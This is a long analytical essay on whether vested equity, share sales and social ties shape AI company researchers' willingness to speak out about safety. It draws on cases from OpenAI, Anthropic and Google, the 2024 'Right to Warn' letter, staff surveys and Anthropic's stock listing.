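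## AI researchers who left and spoke

Some of the AI researchers who have criticised their employers had been rich for years, and others gave up shares to do it. Very few have disclosed what they owned, so for the rest the best evidence of it is how long they had worked at the company and what terms applied when they left.

### Vested units under threat at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He later told the New York Times that he had urged Sam Altman in 2023 to put more time and money into safety, and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024. Under the exit papers, he would lose his vested units within 60 days unless he promised never to criticise the company. He talked it over with his wife and refused to make the promise.

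The New York Times estimated in June 2024 that Kokotajlo stood to lose about $1.7 million, and TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put the figure at about $2 million. In the comments on a LessWrong post by a user called simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that the units were hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If they were worth $2 million, the family would have had about $350,000 left. Losing 85% of one's wealth lowers log utility by 1.90, nearly three times as much as losing half. This calculation leaves out his future earnings, though, and he told people who were worried about him that the family was doing fine.

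In the end he kept the units. On 23 May 2024, before his 60 days were up, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. He doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he has since sold them.

Kokotajlo was willing to forfeit about $2 million, but he lost none of it by speaking out. His willingness is better evidence than the outcome of whether such a threat can silence people, because he decided in April, when he had good reason to expect the loss. The outcome matters more for people who left later, because they had seen OpenAI back down.

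Under OpenAI's exit terms, Kokotajlo could keep the money or the freedom to criticise the company, but not both. He gave up the money, writing that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future but was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied. He also wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it, and another commenter asked whether he could have done more good by signing the non-disparagement agreement and giving the money away. Having to make that choice complicates the claim that wealth frees researchers, which assumes they can use the same fortune both to speak out and to pay for independent work. One person replied that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a major AI company should probably not lead an AI safety organisation or hold a policy job. If others agreed, Kokotajlo would have lost influence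 by signing, and the money could not easily have bought it back.

Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI early in 2023, faced the same threat and signed. In May 2024 he wrote on X that he had agreed to the non-disparagement terms only to avoid losing his vested equity. For over a year he could not criticise the company or even mention the agreement. By his account, the equity clause influenced at least one former employee, although Beth Barnes's recollection of her own case might suggest that it influenced no one. But once OpenAI released him, he mostly spoke about the agreements, so the clause may not have kept him from giving any specific warning about safety.

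William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after about three years there. He announced his departure on LessWrong, and when someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". That September he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about its most advanced systems. His wealth probably changed little in those seven months, but OpenAI had withdrawn its threat. Several former colleagues had also spoken by then, so he was no longer taking the risk alone.

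### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo, Hilton and Saunders signed it, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to share what they know. They said employees could warn the public, but confidentiality agreements hindered them and whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal acts.

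They asked the companies for four commitments:

1. A company would not ban criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested shares and other vested benefits.
2. It would let current and former staff report concerns anonymously to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It would let them raise concerns in public too, provided they protected trade secrets.
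4. If other processes had failed, it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks.

The first commitment does not mention unvested shares, so a company could honor it fully and still dismiss a critic, who would then lose those shares. The third commitment might rule out such a dismissal, but the signers described it as support for a "culture of open criticism", and a commitment like that would be hard to enforce.

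Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected mainly to the fourth commitment. He argued that it would let safety staff publish confidential information on their own judgement, which could be dangerous, and that product teams would stop including those staff in sensitive discussions. The signers had partly anticipated this by accepting that staff should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one existed. But they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, so much of Achiam's objection stands.

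All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name, and he said he had nothing to warn about at his current or past employers. So no current employee complained about their own company under their own name. Unvested shares may explain this, although the four at OpenAI also had salaries and working relationships to protect.

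Two former OpenAI employees also signed anonymously. They had no unvested shares to lose, and 12 days earlier OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested ones. But the company still decided who could sell shares in its tender offers, and it did not relax those rules until later that month. Fear of being excluded from these sales or hope of another job in the industry would explain their caution.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. California's SB 53 has since met part of the second demand. It requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report risks, but only to the company itself.

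### Cash from outside and years of vesting

Geoffrey Hinton's wealth did not depend on his employer's goodwill. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for a company he had formed with two students, and his share was 40%, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021). That is about $17.6 million before tax. He then worked at Google for ten years and presumably earned shares he could sell on the stock market. In May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google.

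His case fits the claim that wealth frees researchers, but at 75 he also had little career left to risk. He accused his employer, Google, of nothing and wrote that it had acted very responsibly. Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Altman and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also signed it, so signing was hardly an act of dissent.

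One of Hinton's two students was Ilya Sutskever, whose 30% share of the sale came to about $13 million. He later helped found OpenAI and, as a board member, reportedly helped drive Altman's brief removal in 2023. He left in May 2024. Eight months later, according to Nolan (2025) in Fortune, he still had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever acted inside the company, then said little in public while he was starting his own AI company. He and Hinton had both had millions in cash from the same sale for a decade. The money may have made both men more independent, but it did not make Sutskever a public critic.

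Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years of work on safety. In January 2025 he announced his departure and called the race towards human-level AI a very risky gamble. Grants usually vest over four years, so his first had probably vested almost completely, although later ones may not have. OpenAI had also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers by then, so he could speak without first having to refuse it, as Kokotajlo had.

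Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes two researchers who resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" and the constant pressure he had felt to set aside what mattered most. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible". Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in the New York Times that she was resigning over advertising in ChatGPT. She did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises about how the ads would work, because the revenue would give it strong incentives to override its own rules.

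Sharma and Hitzig had each been at their company for about two years. On a standard four-year vesting schedule, each would have kept about half of their first equity grant and forfeited the rest, but neither has published a figure. If money helped Sharma leave, it helped him leave the field as well as the company, and his letter gave outsiders little they could act on. Hitzig named a specific decision and explained how it could go wrong. Their finances probably explain little about why their statements differed so much.

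David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports, and OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. What financial stake he held or gave up is not public.

### Little or nothing vested

Jacob Coxon had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, most of it at OpenAI, when he announced on 7 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were locked in a race. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise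 safety to stay ahead, but he expected the race to push companies to cut corners. Gizmodo, a technology news site, noted that he admitted he was revealing no secrets.

He has not disclosed the size of the Anthropic grant he gave up. Suppose it was $4 million over four years, with an eighth of it, or $500,000, vesting at the six-month cliff. Leaving two months before the cliff would have cost him that $500,000, on top of the $3.5 million he would have lost even if he had left just after it. The cliff would have fallen within weeks of Anthropic's listing.

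He may have been able to afford it. OpenAI lets staff sell shares after two years, and he had worked there longer than that, so he may already have had a good deal of cash. But he still held OpenAI equity, which gave him a reason not to criticize that company, and he accused it of irresponsibility anyway while it was preparing its own listing.

Andrew Ho also criticised a company whose shares he still held. He left OpenAI on 29 July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of vested shares that he cannot sell until the company lists and the lock-up ends. He called them a "huge proportion" of his net worth (Roytburg, 2026, *'I'm just stuck'*). The morning after he left, he posted that the leading AI companies were overvalued. He advised former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could, because a 50% fall, which would cost him about $350,000, was plausible.

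If OpenAI had kept its old twelve-month cliff, Ho would have left with no shares. The shorter cliff gave him something to lose, and he spoke anyway. But he probably did not expect one post to affect OpenAI's valuation, and his complaint was about finance, not safety. He also had a business reason to make it. He was starting a company to sell AI laboratories training data for tasks that need judgement, and he argued in part that current models are bad at such tasks.

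Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. By his account, he gave the board a memo about weak security, received an official warning for it, and was dismissed in April 2024, shortly before his equity would have begun to vest. The company cited a leak, which he says involved no sensitive information. It offered him his equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

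OpenAI's promise in May 2024 protected Kokotajlo's units because they had vested, but it didn't protect Aschenbrenner's, which had not. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund.

Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a similar dispute. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026, after she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The company cited alleged misconduct, which she denies. If employees suspect that managers fire people for objecting, they could become more reluctant to risk their own unvested shares by speaking up, even if the suspicion is wrong.

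### Warnings from current employees

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

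Anthropic had filed confidentially for its listing in June and reportedly hoped to complete it in October. Hubinger and Marks have not disclosed their holdings, but senior researchers at the company presumably stood to gain or lose a great deal of money over the next few weeks. Hubinger and Marks still told the public, including investors, that the company's product might lead to catastrophe.

However, Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most worried about AI, so its staff risk less by repeating that worry. In his reply to the 2024 letter, Achiam argued that researchers had always been free to discuss extinction in public, with the support of the companies' leaders, as long as they kept confidential information private. If he was right, a researcher who gives a frightening estimate of the risk is not necessarily dissenting. An accusation that managers broke a promise or skipped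 a test would be a better sign that she felt free to dissent. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is closer to such an accusation than his 10% estimate is.

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually hold more shares, so this counts against the idea that a large stake leads people to believe reassuring arguments. But this is one insider's impression, and money could influence a different belief. A researcher may accept that the danger is enormous and still find it easy to agree that her own company should keep building because a less responsible one would otherwise get there first. According to Marks, fear of such competitors is one reason companies give for continuing.

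Current employees have also become more willing to sign joint statements. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, called for tools to deliberately slow down automated AI development. Signing in a large group reduces each person's risk. Suppose a company would dismiss five signers as an example to the rest, and each signer has $2 million unvested. With 1,300 signers, each has an expected loss of about $7,700, while four people who signed alone could each expect to lose the full $2 million. The request was also milder than an accusation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said two months later that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down.

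### The cases compared

In the table, "unknown" means no reliable figure or account is public. "None known" means no specific threat to the person's shares is publicly known.

| Person and company | Vested shares | Lost by leaving | Threatened | When they spoke | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | Unknown, but rich since 2013 | Unknown | None known | May 2023, on leaving | Endorsed the 2024 letter |
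| Jacob Hilton, OpenAI | Amount unknown | Unknown | All vested units | May 2024, over a year after leaving | Signed the 2024 letter |
| William Saunders, OpenAI | Amount unknown | Unknown | All vested units, under the standard terms | June 2024, four months after leaving | Testified to the Senate |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | $1.7 million to $2 million | No vested units; unvested unknown | All vested units | April 2024, on leaving | OpenAI withdrew its exit terms |
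| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | None, by his account | Close to $1 million, by his account | Offered the equity only if he signed | June 2024, two months after dismissal | Founded an investment fund |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Unknown, after four years | Unknown | None known | January 2025, two months after leaving | Continued to criticise OpenAI |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Unknown, after about two years | Unknown | None known | February 2026, on leaving | Planned to study poetry |
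| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Unknown, after about two years | Unknown | None known | February 2026, on leaving | Unknown |
| Andrew Ho, OpenAI | About $700,000, not yet saleable | Unknown | None known | July 2026, the day after leaving | Started a data company |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | None at Anthropic; some OpenAI equity | Whole Anthropic grant, size unknown | None known | September 2026, on leaving | Two Anthropic team leaders agreed in public |
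| David Robinson, OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | None known | By October 2026, on leaving | OpenAI said it was strengthening controls |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Unknown | Nothing, as he stayed | None known | September 2026, while employed | No reported penalty |

The table gives dollar figures only for Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Ho, and two of those figures are self-reported. All but one of the people in the table spoke only after leaving. This may be because unvested shares restrain current staff, but it may also be because people who object strongly to a company don't want to work there.

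### Colleagues who kept quiet

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI left within several months. Only a few of them became public critics, and the same people keep speaking out. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo and Saunders were all among the twelve former employees who tried to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2025.

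These cases can't show whether wealth makes people more likely to speak unless we also know how rich the silent leavers were. Suppose 100 researchers leave a company and ten of them criticise it, eight of whom have more than $1 million in vested shares. If 80 of the 100 leavers are that rich, one in ten speaks in both the richer and the poorer group, so wealth makes no difference. If only 40 are that rich, the richer leavers are six times as likely to speak. If 95 are, the poorer leavers are almost five times as likely. The share of long-serving staff at OpenAI and Anthropic with more than $1 million is probably high, so a list of rich critics is not by itself good evidence that wealth frees people to speak.

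Figures for how much cash researchers have would matter more than the totals, and they are even harder to find. A researcher with $5 million in vested shares may have sold none of them, or may have sold most and perhaps spent the proceeds on a house. Coxon has said he holds OpenAI equity, but not whether he has sold any.

Critics also differ from their colleagues in how much they value the freedom to speak. Kokotajlo expected to lose 85% of his family's wealth and refused anyway, so under the logarithmic formula he valued that freedom at 1.90 or more. Someone who valued it that highly would give up a $2 million grant with $350,000 in savings, and more readily with $35 million. Money can change the decision only for people who care less than he did. They stay silent when they have little money, and when they have plenty they may object in a meeting or resign without a statement, so few of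 them would appear in a table like this one.

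## Friends, mission and reputation at AI companies

A researcher with $20 million in cash can still lose her friends, her access to the best models and her reputation in a small field if she criticises her employer. Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's exit papers, listed the companies' informal power over people and their colleagues among the main reasons researchers hold back criticism.

### What AI staff tell surveyors

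The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that helps AI company staff raise concerns, surveyed employees of the leading developers. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who also donates to AIWI, summarized the results in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was seriously concerning. None was confident that regulators would understand such a concern and act on it effectively.

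Labenz's summary did not include the number of respondents, and unanimity is much more likely in a small group. If 20 people had all given the same answer, about one in seven staff could still disagree. People who fill in a whistleblowing group's survey are also probably more worried than their colleagues.

Still, money does little to remove these obstacles. A rich researcher who isn't sure that what she saw is dangerous, and who expects no regulator to understand it, has little reason to risk reporting it. She mostly needs a second opinion, which AIWI already offers for free by connecting staff anonymously with independent experts.

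AIWI also interviewed insiders and quotes two of them in its appeal *Call on AI companies*. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the company's whistleblowing procedures. The other expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes similar interviews with engineers in technology, finance and chip-making. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, concluded that raising concerns "costs you professionally". An engineer who does so could get a smaller next equity grant, but also duller projects or fewer invitations to meetings, which savings cannot make up for.

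Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% named the fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% the fear of losing equity or vesting. On those figures, vesting everyone's shares immediately would leave the more common fear in place. But the survey covered AI workers in general and asked about worries over accuracy and capability as well as safety, so some respondents may have kept quiet about problems such as an exaggerated product demonstration.

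Better figures may come from a survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what stops people from speaking up and includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

### Friends, partners and housemates

The people who built these companies have long been close. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed its staff's personal ties on the page announcing the grant. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, where Karnofsky took a job. Anyone in that house who attacked OpenAI in public would have been living with two of its researchers. The field was tiny then, so this is a poor guide to how an ordinary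 engineer lives in 2026.

A researcher whose partner works at the same company has even more to lose by criticizing it. If Ruth, the invented researcher with $2.4 million in unvested options, is married to a colleague with a similar grant, her criticism could damage his prospects as well as hers. Her cash could cover his lost pay but not replace a job he loves.

Social pressure also troubled whistleblowers in other fields. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in 40% to 80% of them. Financial incentives played a part in only 27%, although rewards were rarely on offer. Everyone in the sample eventually spoke out, so the study cannot show how many others stayed silent because of fear, social pressure or doubt.

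Friends can also make dissent easier. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and planned to explain his reasons later. Then Jacob Coxon resigned, and within days Benton published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He also vouched for the sincerity of the warning from his former manager, Evan Hubinger. In the experiments on whistleblowing, participants tended to avoid people who reported their colleagues. But at a company where many colleagues privately share a worry, someone who voices it may gain their respect, at least if she accuses the industry rather than her colleagues.

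### References, access and computing power

Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so a researcher who falls out with one of them has few places to go. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that his safety team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month. A critic can therefore find another laboratory, at least if the complaint is about one company and not the whole industry.

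Labenz was testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and thought the testing was inadequate. He asked friends in the AI safety community for advice, then took his concerns to the board. OpenAI dropped him from the programme because he had complained.

Access to AI companies' internal models may soon become more valuable. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside are debating whether to keep future models internal. A former employee with $10 million could rent computers and hire assistants, but she couldn't examine the unreleased models unless the company let her.

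Whistleblowers' careers vary a great deal after they speak up. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* follows six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies. Three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company he or she criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but has not found work. AIWI chose these six from more than 70 cases, so the proportions mean little.

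AIWI also lists sixteen cases, most from a single year, in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. Anonymity should protect friendships and job references as well as shares, but it is getting harder to keep. In one of these cases, OpenAI's security team had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked stories with internal messages and documents to identify which employees had seen the information.

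Being fired can also damage a reputation in ways money does not repair. When OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, it accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The company says her objections had nothing to do with the firing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. Even a very rich employee might hesitate to object if she thought she could be fired and accused of something outsiders cannot check.

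### The best available developer

Some researchers keep quiet because they think their company is better than the others. Anthropic argues in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Someone who accepts this can think her employer is taking terrible risks and still want it to succeed.

She may also fear that criticism would help a worse rival. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped, because if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they carry on, they may take part in enormous harm.

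Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if her company leads and 15% if a rival does. She thinks a public accusation has a 20% chance of handing the lead to the rival, which adds one percentage point to the risk. She also thinks it has a 10% chance of bringing in rules that would cut the risk to 5%, which removes half a point. Speaking out would therefore raise the risk by half a point overall, and having more money wouldn't change that, so she stays silent.

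If she thought the rival no worse than her own company, the same calculation would favor speaking. Her silence therefore depends on the 15%, which is a guess about people she doesn't work with, and everyone around her has reasons to guess high. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio admits to this kind of error, saying that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Such attachment to the work may bias a researcher as much as a share grant would.

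Others may have stopped weighing their options. Coxon told TIME, in a passage Bengio quotes, that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues. They accepted that the race would go on and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

### The staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. The company announced his return within five days of his removal.

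Altman's removal put in doubt a pending tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation earlier that year. Staff may have been protecting their money, but the timing alone does not prove it.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, gave a more mixed account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She recalled that staff believed OpenAI would fall apart unless he came back. Some were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, while others loved their team or cared about the work. She added that people were afraid to oppose him. Toner was on the losing side, but she described the motives of the staff who opposed her generously.

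The tender offer alone cannot explain the signatures. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 had joined since then. At most 70 people did not sign, so at least 325 of these newcomers did. They had no vested units to sell, because grants at the time did not start vesting until an employee had worked there for twelve months. But their unvested grants might have become worthless if the company had collapsed.

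Signing was also fairly safe. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone and promised to match their pay, and after the first few hundred people signed, the board could hardly punish anyone. Employees had reason to sign whether they wanted to get rich, were loyal to their friends or believed in OpenAI's mission, so we can't tell from the letter which motive mattered most. A similar crisis just after a tender offer closed would have been more informative.

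### A question for job candidates

Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about how money influences their staff. The company has reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, citing Axios). One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous website for employees, that they had honestly answered that they would not be happy. Dario Amodei has reportedly expressed concern that the company's huge financial incentives could make it harder to keep people who are committed to its mission.

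The question is good evidence of what worries Anthropic's leaders, but it is a poor test of candidates, who can easily guess the answer the company wants. It also tests whether they would accept management's decision to stop, while a dissenter has to oppose management's decision to carry on. Someone who would give up a fortune because Amodei thought it right might trust him too much to oppose him.

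### Whether to leave or stay

Bengio addressed his October 2026 appeal to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He grants that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claims that America must get ahead of China and that one company must get ahead of the others because only it would use the technology morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely, and he doubts that governments will regulate them in time.

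He is also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design, though he has little obvious financial reason to do so. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

The usual reply, which Benton reports, is that less careful people would replace those who leave. The strength of that reply depends on the job. Losing a hard-to-replace engineer who trains models slows the company down, which is what Bengio wants, but losing a hard-to-replace safety tester may lead the company to release the same model with fewer checks. Bengio would presumably answer that the tester's work was helping the company release the model. Some tests do help, but one that uncovers a serious flaw can also delay or stop a release.

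The companies show some signs of restraint. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company attributed these steps to objections from staff. But several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profit first.

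Researchers who stay can also speak publicly. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that researchers want a bigger say on safety, and that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy. Current employees are harder for outside groups to ignore than people who have left, because nobody can dismiss them as bitter former employees.

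Arguing from inside works only if critics can keep their jobs. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's whistleblower channel runs through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's latest firings show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. But OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of sharing confidential material, so their case is weak evidence about what happens to employees who object only through official channels.

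Benton chose to leave Anthropic without giving up influence over the companies. He is joining METR, which Barnes runs, to assess AI systems from outside, and he wants to prove that independent checks are possible. Outside assessment addresses the fear of helping a worse rival better than resignation alone, because checks that apply to every company give none of them an advantage.

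## Share sales and stock market listings

A share sale can turn a researcher's paper wealth into cash within a day. OpenAI and Anthropic have let staff sell far more of their shares since 2024, and Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 created a public market for its shares. Each sale makes a researcher less dependent on the company for money she has already earned, but she still depends on it for shares she has yet to earn.

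### Tender offers from 2024 to 2026

Until a company lists, its staff sell mainly through tender offers, and the company decides the terms.

| Sale | Total | Company's valuation | Limit per person | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2024 | Unknown | $86 billion | $10 million for current staff, $2 million for former staff | Current and former staff |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion | $10 million | Current and former staff who had held their shares for two years |
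| Anthropic, 2025 | Unknown | $61.5 billion | A fifth of their holdings, up to $2 million | Current and former staff with two years' service |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | $30 million | Current and former staff who had held their shares for two years |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Reportedly up to $6 billion | About $350 billion | Unknown | Staff, on terms not made public |
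| OpenAI, August 2026 | $7 billion | $852 billion | Unknown | Staff, on terms not made public |

In the December 2024 sale, the Japanese investor SoftBank paid $210 a share. Only some Anthropic employees had sold part of their shares before the company filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

By the end of 2025, a long-serving OpenAI employee with enough vested shares could have sold $50 million worth, while one at Anthropic could have sold $2 million worth. OpenAI also produced more public critics in those years, which would fit the idea that cash frees researchers to dissent. But the comparison is weak, because OpenAI was older and larger, and its exit agreements had given people who left an extra grievance.

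Staff who sold early gave up large gains in exchange for their independence. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between its 2025 sale and its listing. Shares that an employee sold for $2 million in 2025 would have been worth nearly $49 million at the listing, ignoring the new shares the company issued in between. An employee who expects that kind of growth has a strong reason to keep her shares, even if she would like to be less dependent on the company.

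OpenAI's staff still depend on the company's own share sales. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but by late October observers expected it to list in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's shares were said to be less sought after in private trading than before. A shortage of buyers would hurt former employees most, because OpenAI gives current staff priority.

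### Who holds the $232 billion

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, above the $83 offering price, and closed at $97.17. At that closing price, the staff's options and other awards were worth more than $270 billion, according to Cameron. The usual estimate of $232 billion, or $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees, is based on the offering price.

Employees' holdings vary widely around the average. The data platform Hill estimates that at most 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each. If so, the other 2,500 together hold less than $25 billion, about a tenth of the total, and the richer group averages at least $74 million each. Hill also counts 598 people other than the founders with at least $100 million, while Fore cites a lower count of at least 400.

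Wealth at Anthropic depends heavily on when a person joined. Options granted by the end of 2023 and not yet exercised cost an average of $0.52 a share to exercise, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic即将上市* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Someone with 100,000 of those options would have gained about $8.2 million at the offering price. The same account says a 2024 job advertisement for an administrator to manage executives' diaries and expenses offered shares as an important part of the pay. Hill's chief executive expects some early junior staff to end up richer than executives who joined shortly before the listing.

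The employees who gained most from the listing may therefore not be the ones who know most about the dangers of new models. An administrator who joined in 2023 may be able to retire. A researcher who joined in 2026 and tests the newest model may be the first to see a problem, but has hardly any vested shares.

The vested portion of the $232 billion is harder to establish. The research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had vested equity worth at least $1 million before tax, at a company valuation of $1.35 trillion. Hill's estimate gives the same number of people, but it uses a threshold ten times higher and appears to include unvested shares. If Sacra is right, at least 2,500 of the current staff had less than $1 million vested, though the higher listing price would have put a few of them above that level. Both firms relied on models, and Reuters could not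 check the results.

The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* puts the holdings of people hired in the past two years at $10 million to $35 million, and the amount they could sell on the first day at $0.5 million to $1.5 million. If they could sell a tenth of their vested shares, about half of their shares must have vested. That looks too high, because on a standard four-year schedule only someone who joined two full years earlier would have vested half of their first grant. The holdings also look too large, since they would put nearly everyone at the company above $10 million, whereas Hill's estimate is about half.

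### When staff may sell

Anthropic's lock-up lasts longer than the usual six months and ends in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the dates given in the prospectus.

| Date | Shares released | Who probably benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million | Directors and officers other than the founders, current and former employees, consultants |
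| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | Outside investors |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | Outside investors |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | Outside investors |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | Outside investors |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | Staff and outside investors |
| In steps over the following year | The rest | Everyone still locked up |

The last column is partly inferred. The four winter releases include Class N shares, which belong mainly to Anthropic's business partners. Reports of the staff rules also don't mention any sales between the first day, when employees could sell up to 10%, and the results, when they may sell another 35%.

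The percentages fit the share counts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the first-day limit was 10% of the group's locked-up securities, which implies that the group held about 3.15 billion. Another 35% would be about 1.1 billion shares, roughly two-thirds of the release after the results. The group will be able to sell the remaining 55% in later steps.

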